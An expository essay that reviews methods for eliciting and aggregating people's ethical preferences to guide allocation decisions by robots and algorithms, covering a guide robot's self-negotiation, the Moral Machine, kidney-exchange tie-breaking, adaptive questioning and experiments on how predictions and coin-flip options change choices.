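| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The robot is already guiding Alice, who has a small child and is in a hurry, when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts. It settles the matter by "self-negotiation", in which it makes offers on behalf of each user in turn and evaluates them with the other user's ranks. An offer consists of a goal, such as reaching the pharmacy, and some of the conditions that support it. The procedure runs as follows:

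1. The interrupting user goes first, so the robot puts forward Bob's request with his one condition, being elderly.
2. It scores this offer with Alice's ranks, which give 2, and compares it with everything that is true of Alice, which gives 4 + 3 = 7. Because 2 − 7 is negative, it rejects the offer.
3. It then makes a counter-offer for Alice that reveals one condition, the child.
4. Bob's ranks give 5 for the child and 4 for being elderly. Because 5 − 4 is positive, the robot accepts the offer and stays with Alice.

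The robot never reveals Alice's hurry, which would have raised her total in Bob's profile from 5 to 8. The order of disclosure can matter. If the robot had revealed the hurry first, Alice would have had 3 against Bob's 4 in his profile. Bob has no second condition to offer, so under the published rule the negotiation would have ended without agreement. The robot would then have used a default such as first come, first served, which would also have let Alice keep it, but not because of anyone's ethical preferences.

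An earlier system from the same group used two robots, one per user. They revealed one condition at a time, which limited what each robot learned about the other's user. Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that a single robot holds both users' complete data, which it deletes afterwards. It could compare 8 with 4 and 7 with 2 directly. They keep the offers because they want a step-by-step procedure that can explain its decisions, rather than one calculation over complete ranked lists.

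The design has an important advantage over pooling everyone's scores. The robot only compares two totals from the same profile, so it doesn't matter if Bob tends to give higher numbers than Alice. Reichert and colleagues also stress that the ranks apply to everyone. If Alice has small children and gives a high rank to people who do, she benefits but also has to give way to other parents.

For some pairs of users, the robot would still go to whoever interrupts, even though neither profile gives a reason to favor that person. Suppose Carla is elderly and ranks small children at 5 and the elderly at 1, while Dan has a small child and the opposite ranks. Each would let the other go first, so whichever of them interrupts gets the robot, because under the other's ranks the offer is accepted at once.

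Less generous users can also exploit the rules. Alice loses the robot only if her own ranks put Bob first. If neither user gives way, she keeps it under the first-come, first-served rule. She could therefore give a 5 to each of her own conditions and a 1 to everything else. Reichert and colleagues propose verifying some claims, for instance by scanning a boarding pass, but that would confirm only that a user is in a hurry, not that the ranks are sincere. They assume a cooperative environment and leave strategic behavior to future work.

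### What adding the ranks assumes

Alice gives her highest rank, 5, to people with health conditions. Suppose two strangers need the robot, one with a health condition and the other elderly, disabled and anxious in crowds. The second stranger goes first, because Alice's ranks for those three traits add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Alice may be happy with that, but she said only that health conditions matter more to her than each of the other three traits.

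The result depends on numbers that her order doesn't determine. The last column below keeps Alice's order exactly, including the ties, and changes only the numbers:

| Give precedence to | Alice's ranks | Same order, different numbers |
|---|---|---|
| People with health conditions | 5 | 5 |
| People with a small child | 4 | 3 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 2 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 2 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 1 |
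| Disabled people | 2 | 1 |

The second stranger now scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and loses to the health condition. Alice's order alone gives the robot no basis for using one column instead of the other.

Reichert and colleagues justify the sum on two grounds: they want moral preferences to act as soft constraints, which other considerations can outweigh, and they describe the scoring as inspired by utilitarianism, with each user supplying the values. The first point has some force. The obvious alternative is to compare the highest-ranked condition on each side and use the rest only to break ties, but then no combination of other needs could outweigh a minor health condition. This is a reason to let lesser claims add up, but it doesn't establish how fast they should.

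A better defense is that the numbers express more than an order. For the two-robot system, *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) calls them grades and says that they express how important each disposition is to the user. Someone who knows that the robot will add the grades can choose them accordingly, but few people could do this without help, because they would have to foresee the result of every combination. The app could show users a few combinations, such as the two strangers, and let them adjust the grades. Researchers can also estimate weights from people's choices between cases.

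Even well-chosen grades can count the same need twice, or more often if designers divide it into more entries. The sum assumes that a disability adds the same amount whether or not the person is also elderly, which is the independence condition from the theory of additive scores. Many people would regard an 80-year-old's difficulty in walking as one claim on the robot, not two. One of Memon and colleagues' invented users is both "pregnant" and in need of "pre-natal care". Their profiles have separate entries for pregnancy and general medical needs, so one pregnancy could earn points under both.

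### Trials with invented users

Memon and colleagues tested their system on two small TurtleBot 4 robots, each acting for one user, in an airport scenario and a hospital scenario. They wrote ten personas and gave each one grades for 17 dispositions in both places. Their Alice is a pregnant athlete with an injured leg, and their Bob is a retired teacher with some leg pain of his own. Some of their grades change a good deal with the context:

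| Give precedence to | Alice, airport | Alice, hospital | Bob, airport | Bob, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The injured | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| The elderly | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| An accompanied minor | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Alice ranks an accompanied minor above injured people at the airport but below them in the hospital, so no single ranking could represent her preferences in both places. Neither robot gave way at the airport, but Bob's robot let Alice go first in the hospital.

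The ten personas form 45 pairs, and each pair negotiated four times in each place. The robots reached agreement in 140 of 180 runs at the airport (77.8%) and 132 of 180 in the hospital (73.3%). The remaining runs, about a quarter, would have needed a default such as first come, first served. Memon and colleagues suggest that the narrow scale from 1 to 5 may have made agreement less likely by keeping the totals close together.

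For 16 of the 45 pairs, the result differed between the airport and the hospital. Memon and colleagues attribute this to the change in grades, but the personas' conditions also changed. Bob, for example, is rushing to a flight at the airport but counts as injured at the hospital. The 16 differences therefore mix changes in preference with changes in the personas' conditions. Because the researchers invented the grades, the figure also doesn't show how often real people's priorities shift between an airport and a hospital.

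Every outcome matched what the researchers had worked out by hand from the profiles. Reichert and colleagues got the same perfect score in simulation, with ten fictional users and 90 cases. These results show that the software follows its rules correctly, but they can't show that the rules are good, because the expected answers came from the same profiles and conditions. Which user interrupted also made no difference in the simulation, so none of the test pairs can have been like Carla and Dan.

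Both systems are fast. The two robots took an average of 0.67 seconds to negotiate. The single robot took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, including about 1 second to start up. Reichert and colleagues summarize this as a response within 1.5 seconds. Memon and colleagues call their approach scalable, meaning that computing time grows roughly linearly with the number of rounds of offers. They tried random profiles with up to 300 dispositions. On the robots' own computers, the average time rose from 0.3 seconds, with 25 dispositions and a tenth of the conditions active, to 11.5 seconds, with 100 dispositions and every condition active. They consider the slowest cases unrealistic because a user would have to be, for example, both a child and elderly.

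The work for users also grows with the number of dispositions and contexts, though neither team measured it. Seventeen dispositions in two contexts take 34 grades, and 100 dispositions in 20 contexts would take 2,000. Reichert and colleagues admit that a profile of 100 is unlikely because a user would have to rank every entry. Grading is still quicker than comparing pairs, since six dispositions in 20 contexts need 120 grades or 300 comparisons. Someone also has to decide which contexts need separate grades. Memon and colleagues store each context as a simple list of facts and say this method is "not scalable" to complex situations.

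Both teams plan studies with real users, who could say whether they endorse the results. Their answers would be most revealing when their own ranks make them wait. For example, someone who gave elderly people a 4 on a form at home may feel differently when they have to wait because the robot has gone to the pharmacy with Bob.

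## Choice experiments between two patients

In a choice experiment, respondents only say which patient should come first, and researchers look for numbers that would explain the answers. This differs from asking a robot's user to grade dispositions from 1 to 5, where the user has to supply the numbers.

### From choices to weights

Most of these studies use a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model or the model itself, which turns a lead in score into a chance of being chosen. For patients described by attributes, researchers usually assume that the score is linear. The log odds of choosing patient A over patient B then equal the weighted sum of the differences between them:

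ln(*P*(A) / *P*(B)) = *w*₁(*A*₁ − *B*₁) + *w*₂(*A*₂ − *B*₂) + …

Here *P*(A) is the chance that a respondent chooses A, *A*₁ is A's level on the first attribute, and *w*₁ is that attribute's weight.

Suppose each year of life gained has a weight of 0.08 and each year waited a weight of 0.15. Ada would gain 20 years and has waited 1, while Ben would gain 10 and has waited 5. Ada's advantage in life gained is worth 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 and Ben's longer wait is worth 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, which leaves Ada ahead by 0.2. The odds of choosing Ada are *e*^0.2, or about 1.22 to 1, so respondents should choose her about 55% of the time.

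Researchers have to work back from the 55% to the weights, and one pair of patients is not enough. Weights of 0.10 and 0.20 also put Ada ahead by 0.2, and so do weights of 0.02 and 0. A second question can distinguish between them. If two patients would gain equally but one has waited four years longer, then under the three sets of weights, 65%, 69% and 50% of answers would favor the patient who has waited longer. With many pairs, no weights fit every percentage exactly, so the software picks the ones that make the actual answers most probable.

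The ratio of the weights gives the trade-off. Here a year of waiting is worth 0.15 / 0.08, or about 1.9 years of life. The size of the weights shows how consistently the answers follow the attributes. Doubling both weights leaves the trade-off unchanged but raises the predicted chance of choosing Ada from 55% to 60%.

If 55% of respondents choose Ada over Ben, every respondent may be nearly torn, or 55% may be sure of Ada and 45% sure of Ben. Researchers can tell these apart only by asking the same people the same question more than once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues did this with pairs much like Ada and Ben in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) and found some of both. Respondents disagreed with one another and also changed 10–18% of their own answers to the controversial pairs.

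In one of those pairs, the first patient had waited seven years, would gain five years of life and was of normal weight. The second had waited three years, would gain ten, was obese, had two elderly dependents and could work longer hours. About 72% of answers favored the first patient. The longer wait may explain this, or the obesity, or both. To separate these effects, researchers need many pairs in which the attributes vary independently.

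### The Moral Machine

The best-known experiment of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. Visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 types of character, including a pregnant woman, a male executive, a homeless person and a dog.

Visitors see 13 scenes in a session. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test six attributes, with two scenes for each: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The website also randomizes which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible scenes, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

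In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. For each attribute, the researchers calculated an average marginal component effect, the difference between the chances of sparing characters with and without the attribute, averaged over everything else in the scene. The effect for age was 0.49. Since one group always survives, this means participants spared the young about 75% of the time and the elderly about 25%. The other two strongest preferences were for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. Participants also favored women, the fit and people of higher status, but less strongly.

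The averages are useful because the scenes were generated at random. Young characters were passengers or jaywalkers about as often as old ones, so neither role can explain the gap of 0.49. The calculation also doesn't assume that the attributes' effects are additive, which is the assumption Kagan attacked.

However, the average depends on the mix of scenes. Suppose the gap were 0.70 when pedestrians cross legally and 0.28 when they jaywalk. The average would be 0.49 with an even mix and 0.66 in a city where nine out of ten pedestrians cross legally. A carmaker could not learn from either average what people want when a child is jaywalking.

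Preferences also depend on the respondents. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France. The Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Among the 492,921 people who answered questions about themselves, splitting the sample by gender, age, income, education, politics or religion never reversed a preference.

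The visitors were self-selected, and the researchers warn policymakers not to treat the results as final. The results do fit with other surveys, since people in countries those surveys found culturally closer to the United States also gave answers more similar to those of Americans. The scenes are also artificial because everyone's age and fate are certain, which a real car could never assume.

### Letting 1.3 million models vote

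While that analysis was still under way, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the website's data to build a system that makes the decisions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, they use 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people to learn a model of each person's preferences, then decide new dilemmas by a vote among the models. They meant the vote only for cases in which the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

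Each person's model is a set of weights on 23 features, such as the number of girls in the group and whether the group is crossing legally. The researchers used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a relative of Bradley–Terry that assumes bell-shaped random variation in each option's score. A car can't evaluate 1.3 million models in a split second, so the researchers averaged the weights in advance. The car picks the option with the highest score under the average weights.

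They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once the averaging is done, even though different rules often pick different winners. Any rule that treats the options alike and never penalizes one for gaining support will accept the option with the highest average score as a winner.

But averaging people's weights can favor a different patient than a vote would. With the earlier weights of 1, 2 and 6 for a year of waiting, the average favors Ben, although two of the three people favor Ada. Noothigattu and colleagues checked how often this happens by comparing the averaged model with a vote among models sampled from the 1.3 million. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Conflicts like the one in the three-person example must therefore have been rare in these data, at least as the models represent them.

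It is harder to tell whether the models represent the people, because the average voter made only about 14 comparisons, and many different sets of 23 weights would usually fit all of those answers. In a simulation with ten features and 20 voters, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. The researchers hope that much of the error cancels out across so many people. They also point to a later project that allocated donated food in Pittsburgh, where many participants answered as many as 100 questions and the models predicted about 90% of their comparisons.

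Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the two people who prefer Ada both claimed to give waiting no weight, the average would fall from 3 to 2 and Ada would get the kidney. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyzes how a majority and a minority group would behave under averaging. Whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group can gain by changing its reported weights, the majority gets its way in every case. Averaging then loses its main attraction for a minority, that the minority's views should at least pull the result in its direction. Choosing one voter at random to decide would remove the incentive to lie, but the paper finds other fundamental problems with that method.

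### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used survey answers to guide a simulated kidney exchange. A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. If Ada's donor matches Ben and Ben's donor matches Ada, the two pairs can swap donors. Swaps can also involve more pairs, and an algorithm searches for the set of swaps that helps the most patients. Often several sets help the same number, and a standard algorithm picks one of them arbitrarily. The researchers wanted to break these ties according to public preferences.

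They began by asking 100 people, recruited online, to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and dropped anything the US system already used. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favor and 10 against. Next were health problems that people are thought to control, such as those from drinking (53 to 5), and other health problems (44 to 9). Dependents came fourth (18 to 5), and the researchers kept only the top three. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its count.

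Each attribute then had two levels: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. In a new group of 289 people, each person judged all 28 pairs, choosing one patient each time with no option to say their claims were equal. This took seven minutes on average and produced 8,092 comparisons.

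The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry score *p* to each profile, so that the chance of choosing profile *i* over profile *j* is *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). This is the same model as before, with *p* equal to *e* raised to the earlier score.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
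| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

Because each profile has its own score, the table allows a rough test of whether the attributes' effects are additive. If they were, being young would multiply the score by the same factor whatever the patient's other attributes, but the factor is about 14 for healthy light drinkers and about 9 for healthy heavy drinkers. An additive formula would get the broad order right but miss some of the detail.

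The top profile's score is more than four times the second's, so the model predicts that people will choose it over the second about 81% of the time. This doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues considered this the method's main limitation, because the algorithm adds up the scores as if they measured the benefit to society.

Adding up the scores can change who gets a kidney. Suppose one set of swaps would save the best-ranked and the worst-ranked patient, and another would save two patients of the second-ranked type. With the scores in the table, the first set wins by 1.003 to 0.472. Freedman and colleagues also tried evenly spaced scores that keep the same order, from 1 for the top profile down to 0.993 for the bottom one. With those, the second set wins by 1.998 to 1.993. But in their simulations, each type of patient was matched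 at nearly the same rate with either version of the scores. Almost all of the effect came from the order of the profiles, so the objection is right in principle but made little difference to this use of the scores.

The algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then searches the solutions that match that many for the one with the highest total score. The researchers used the scores only to break ties because they had never asked anyone to choose between, say, two patients of one type and three of another.

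They ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, with a pool modeled on the US exchange. Both algorithms matched about 62% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every profile at about that rate. The one that used the scores matched the three top profiles substantially more often and the three bottom profiles substantially less often, and the best-ranked patients found a match nearly twice as often as the worst-ranked.

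Nearly all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs found a match at about the same high rate under either algorithm. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood could therefore become much less likely to find a match, while one with an easily matched blood type would be little affected.

Respondents chose which of two patients should get a single kidney, but nobody asked them how such choices should add up across groups over time. The scores derived from their answers rank types of patient without regard to the rest of the pool, even if one type keeps losing ties. Someone who would choose the younger patient every time might still object to a system that gives one group little more than half another group's chance of a kidney over five years.

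Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights. A real exchange would need to distinguish more than two ages. The researchers would also want patients, donors and surgeons to be involved, and experts to advise on questions such as the outlook for someone who has had skin cancer.

### Choosing the next question

With eight profiles, respondents could judge every pair, but five attributes at five levels each produce 3,125 profiles and almost 4.9 million pairs, so researchers have to select which pairs to show. Adaptive questioning, which computer scientists call active learning, uses a person's earlier answers to pick the next question.

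Under the linear model, a respondent who chooses Ada over Ben values a year of waiting at less than 2.5 years of life. A good next question would split the remaining range in half. For example, it could offer two patients who differ by five years of life gained and four years of waiting, who tie if a year of waiting is worth 1.25 years of life. Four such questions narrow the range from 2.5 to about 0.16. A random question might compare Ada with someone who has waited less and would gain less, and the answer would not narrow the range.

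Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested when choosing questions adaptively reduces the number needed. They simulated respondents, asked each one up to 50 questions, and checked how well the fitted linear model predicted 1,000 new answers. One adaptive method chose the pair that was closest to a tie under the current model. The other, a Bayesian method, used estimates of its uncertainty to choose the question with the highest expected information. When preferences were linear and stable, both methods predicted answers more accurately than random questioning did.

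The advantage shrank or disappeared when the linear model was wrong. Some simulated respondents followed if-then rules, such as favoring anyone over 50 regardless of exact age. With few attributes, the adaptive methods did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. With many attributes, the Bayesian method was slightly ahead after 30 questions. The results were similar when respondents cared about combinations of attributes or about facts missing from the descriptions. A few combinations reduced accuracy only a little, but the more there were, the less the model could predict, whichever method selected the questions.

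Adaptive questions can make a wrong model look right. Suppose a respondent puts anyone who has waited five years ahead of anyone who hasn't, and otherwise goes by life gained. This person chooses Ben over Ada, so the program infers that a year of waiting is worth more than 2.5 years of life. It raises Ada's gain to 30 years and then to 50, and the respondent still chooses Ben. The program now values a year of waiting at more than 10 years of life. Given two patients who have waited one year and three years, it will favor the one who has waited three, even if the other would live 15 years longer. The respondent would choose the other patient, but the program doesn't ask about this pair because its model already implies an answer.

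Changes of mind during the survey also caused problems. With five attributes, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions within 10 or 20 questions of an early change. With ten attributes and a change after question 20 or 30, both adaptive methods did as badly as random questions or worse for the rest of the survey, because their later questions were based on answers that no longer applied. Random slips were less harmful. The Bayesian method kept its lead when respondents had fixed weights but sometimes misjudged close cases, and lost it when the weights varied from one question to the next.

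These results come from simulated respondents, so they show which conditions matter but not how often real people meet them. Keswani and colleagues suggest discounting early answers or letting the model include combinations of attributes, but a designer has to suspect the problem before choosing either remedy. An easier precaution would be to include some random questions and check whether the model predicts the answers. In the example above, one question about two short waits would have exposed the mistake.

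### Taking the weights to another setting

A well-designed choice experiment measures, within its own setting, how much of one listed attribute people would give up on average for more of another, which they find hard to state directly. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), whose review *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* covers 277 studies, count this among the method's strengths, along with researchers' control over what respondents see. They also list weaknesses. Choices don't reveal respondents' motives, and because they are hypothetical, they may differ from the choices respondents would make if a patient's life depended on it. Nearly all the health studies in the review that used such surveys assumed that people add up weighted attributes, and only one allowed for respondents who find some trade-offs, such as money against lives, morally unacceptable.

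The last weakness matters most to a designer who wants to reuse the weights. Suppose two respondents choose Ben over Ada in every version of the question. One thinks people should be served in the order they arrived, while the other assumes that someone who has waited five years must be close to death. Their answers give waiting the same weight, but only the first would want a guide robot in a shopping mall to serve whoever called it first. Similarly, the people in the kidney study who ranked heavy drinkers lower may have blamed them for their illness or expected the new kidney to fail sooner. A hospital allocating hip replacements would need to know which reason they had, because the second might not apply there.

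*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the Moral Machine's country averages to audit social robots run by language models. In one version of the data it describes, the country with the weakest preference on each attribute gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. These scores compare countries and don't measure how much an attribute matters, so people in a country that scores 0 for sparing the young may still spare them far more often than the elderly.

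Even the original averages reflect preferences about who should die in a crash. Someone who would save a child before a pensioner in a crash may well want a robot to help the pensioner first with a heavy bag, since the child loses nothing by waiting a minute. The crash data can't show how many people would switch in this way. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people both questions, or randomly assign comparable groups to each setting.

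## Randomised changes to the situation and the question

When researchers randomly assign people to two versions of a question, the groups should be alike except by chance, so a clear gap between their answers must come from the change in the question. Comparing crash data with kidney data can't isolate a cause in this way, because the respondents, the stakes and the wording all differ. Even in a randomised experiment, the gap shows only the net effect. If 60% of both groups put Ada first, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have moved a fifth of people from Ada to Ben and another fifth from Ben to Ada.

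### Adding a prediction

In *How Does Predictive Information Affect Human Ethical Preferences?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested whether seeing a prediction about patients changes how people use other facts about them. They showed paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk 29 pairs of patients who needed the same kidney. One group of workers saw whether each patient had donated a kidney, how long they had waited (from under one year to five years) and whether their kidney disease was at stage 4 or the more severe stage 5. The other group also saw each patient's predicted chance of being alive five years after the transplant, which ranged from 72% to 98%. The four attributes stand for the four families of principles that Persad and colleagues describe.

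The most revealing pairs gave both patients the same prediction, which an additive formula would ignore. The researchers hypothesized that preferences would stay the same in these pairs, but equal predictions changed how people used the other facts. When the predictions differed and favored the patient people already preferred, the preference grew stronger.

Respondents may have had a good reason for this. Suppose Ben has stage 5 disease and Ada has stage 4. Someone who sees only that may worry that Ben is too ill to benefit. If they then learn that both have an 85% chance of survival, the worry disappears, and they can treat the stage purely as a measure of how much Ben needs the kidney. Their priorities haven't changed, but the weight they give to the stage has. Narayanan and colleagues similarly suggest that people may consider which facts a prediction already takes into account. If so,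 a designer can't take weights from a survey that didn't show predictions and add a term for survival later, because those weights already include people's guesses about survival.

A second experiment varied whether the prediction came from an AI or a doctor. Workers relied more on the AI's predictions, and gave the other facts less weight when the prediction came from the AI. On the researchers' measure of influence, AI predictions scored 0.122 higher than doctors' predictions among workers under 40 and 0.027 higher among older workers, although the researchers caution that this breakdown is not causal. A more accurate prediction deserves more weight, but the label "AI" is poor evidence that a prediction is accurate.

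*Just Resource Allocation?* (2022) asked people to choose between households instead of patients. After seeing predictions of outcomes, people switched from favoring the more vulnerable household to favoring better outcomes about a third of the time. When risk predictions were added to the household descriptions, people who favored the vulnerable gave them even more, and people who favored outcomes gave them less. These shifts partly cancel, so a designer who looked only at the average might see little change. Both groups may have had fixed priorities and applied them more sharply with better information, but that is harder to say of the people who switched. They may have noticed a benefit they had overlooked, or may just have found one consideration easier to compare because it came as a number.

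Direct advice also affects choices. In a follow-up with kidney patients, *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that recommendations from an AI with different values had a larger overall effect than those from an AI with similar values. This may be partly because an adviser who already agrees with someone has few chances to change their answer. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) gave people assessments of their own moral preferences about kidney allocation, and the effect differed depending on whether people thought the assessment came from an AI or from human experts. An app that drafts a user's ethical profile and asks them to confirm it may therefore influence the preferences it is meant to record.

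### Who has already been served

Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023) asked in *Local Justice and Machine Learning* whether people's priorities change as an allocation proceeds. They give the example of Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, where staff could not evacuate every patient after a storm. Over several days, the staff moved from favoring the most vulnerable patients to favoring those who stood to benefit most.

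In their survey, a deadly virus is spreading and there is a small monthly supply of a cure. Officials give each batch to one of six overlapping groups: elderly people, the medically vulnerable, caregivers, people who have followed public health advice, military personnel and essential workers. Each of 33 respondents answered 20 questions. For each question, they saw two policies for the next three batches, with the number of people in each group who would be cured, die or remain at risk, and chose the one they considered morally more acceptable. They also wrote a short reason.

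The model gives each state of the epidemic the score

*R* = *w*₁ min(*x*₁, *c*₁) + *w*₂ min(*x*₂, *c*₂) + … + *w*₆ min(*x*₆, *c*₆)

where *x*₁ is the share of the first group already cured, *w*₁ is that group's weight, and *c*₁ is a ceiling above which curing more of the group earns nothing. Suppose caregivers have a weight of 3 and a ceiling of 40%, while elderly people have a weight of 2 and a ceiling of 80%. At the start, curing another tenth of the caregivers adds 0.3 and curing another tenth of the elderly adds 0.2, so caregivers come first. Once 40% of caregivers have had the cure, treating more of them adds nothing, and the elderly come first. The order of the groups reverses although no weight or ceiling has changed.

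A policy's score is the sum of the gains from each batch, with a discount factor that can make earlier gains count for more. The researchers fitted the weights and ceilings to each respondent's choices with the Bradley–Terry model. "History" here means only the number of people cured in each group, so the model can't represent a complaint that officials passed over caregivers three times in a row. The fitted formula also leaves out how many members each group has lost.

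On average, caregivers had the highest priority when few people had been cured. The elderly and people who had followed health advice gained priority later. Military personnel began slightly ahead of essential workers and the medically vulnerable, then fell to last place. Respondents' written reasons generally agreed with their fitted priorities.

This is suggestive evidence at best. Chen and colleagues say that their sample is too small to establish statistical significance. They also observe that each group's average score levels off as more of its members receive the cure, which fits the intuition that further doses matter less. But with a positive weight and a ceiling, the model's scores can only rise and then go flat, so they would have leveled off for almost any set of answers. A stronger test would randomly assign people to an epidemic in which caregivers had already received many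 doses or few, and then offer everyone the same next choice.

If the pattern is real, a fixed ranking of the six groups would be wrong for part of the epidemic. A fixed formula could still work if it took into account who has already been cured and if designers elicited 12 numbers (a weight and a ceiling for each group) instead of six.

### Letting people decline to choose

The Moral Machine made visitors choose which group would die, and they spared the young about 75% of the time. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this apparent preference for unequal treatment comes from the forced-choice format. In several studies they added the option of treating the two sides equally, and most people wanted self-driving cars to do that.

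In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) pointed out that their website had already offered something similar. Visitors who agreed to answer more questions could set a slider for each of nine attributes. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the middle position meant treating them equally. Awad and colleagues regard this as essentially Bigman and Gray's method, except that the slider allows any position, while Bigman and Gray offered three choices.

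If half of visitors wanted equal treatment and chose at random when the website forced them to pick, while the other half always saved the young, the young would survive 50% + 25% = 75% of the time. Both findings could then be true. But if 90% wanted equal treatment and chose at random, the young would survive at most 55% of the time. So if the demand for equality is that widespread, many of the people who want it must tend to save the young when forced to choose.

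They could hold both views without contradicting themselves. Someone may hope that the child survives and still think that a carmaker should not program a preference for children. "Treat them equally" can also express indifference or a wish not to answer. The answer leaves open how an engineer should program the car, because staying on course and choosing at random both ignore age but can kill different people.

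With a kidney, a coin flip is at least a complete instruction. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 15 pairs of patients to two groups. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient. The other group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin, an option that *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) later gave to language models. The answers were as follows, where the "popular" patient is the one who received more votes in a pair:

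| | Had to choose | Could flip a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Popular patient | 751 (83%) | 581 (62%) |
| Other patient | 149 (17%) | 74 (8%) |
| Coin flip | – | 275 (30%) |

Many people who preferred a coin flip evidently leaned toward one patient, although researchers often assume that people who can't decide see the two patients as equal. If that assumption were right, counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient should give the same result as the forced choice. The popular patient got 83% in the forced choice, but gets 77% when coin flips are split this way and 89% when they are ignored. McElfresh and colleagues found that both differences from the forced choice were statistically significant. If the people who chose a patient would have answered the same way with or without the coin-flip option, about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the popular patient under a forced choice.

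In the researchers' example, two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin, most did. A standard model fitted to the forced choices would greatly overstate how much the extra drink matters to people. Suppose 90% choose the lighter drinker. The model would then give one weekly drink a weight equal to the log odds, about 2.2. If a year of life gained has a weight of 0.08, as in the earlier example of Ada and Ben, one drink a week would count as much as about 27 years of life.

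McElfresh and colleagues then tried to find out why people hesitate. In a larger survey, 132 people with the coin option and 132 without it each judged 40 pairs of patients. Of the 106 who used the coin at least once, 29 gave answers that best fit the usual explanation, that the two patients seemed about equal. Another 22 best fit a model in which people hesitate because both patients have strong claims, and none best fit a model in which people hesitate unless one patient is better in every respect. A neural network, which offers no explanation, fit best for 30. These counts are rough because each model had only 20 answers per person to learn from.

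The relative weights were similar with and without the option of a coin flip. Both groups generally favored patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependents. Offering a coin flip therefore seems to leave the order of the attributes unchanged, but it affects whether people think a small difference should decide the outcome. A designer could hold a lottery between patients whose scores differ by less than a set number of points. This would suit people who hesitate to choose between nearly equal patients, but not those who want a lottery whenever both patients have strong claims.

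### Exceptions to a queue

People readily make exceptions to the rule of first come, first served. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned participants to imagine a line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. The participants then judged whether various people could cut in, such as a diabetic who urgently needs sugar, a customer who has dropped a spoon and a customer who wants a sandwich. There were 25 cases. According to their 2022 preprint, 301 of the 407 participants passed the attention check.

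Neither the rule "never cut in line" nor the rule "cut only if you don't want the main thing people are waiting for" fit the answers. The share of participants who approved of cutting varied by degrees from case to case. The researchers take this as a first hint that people weren't following a simple rule. But people following different simple rules would also produce intermediate percentages.

Participants also rated how cutting would affect the person who cut and the people in line, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut. The last rating tracked their judgments most closely. The benefit to the person cutting had no detectable effect of its own, which is surprising because the cases included a diabetic who needed sugar. Urgency may have affected judgments through the last rating, since people may welcome a rule that would help them in an emergency.

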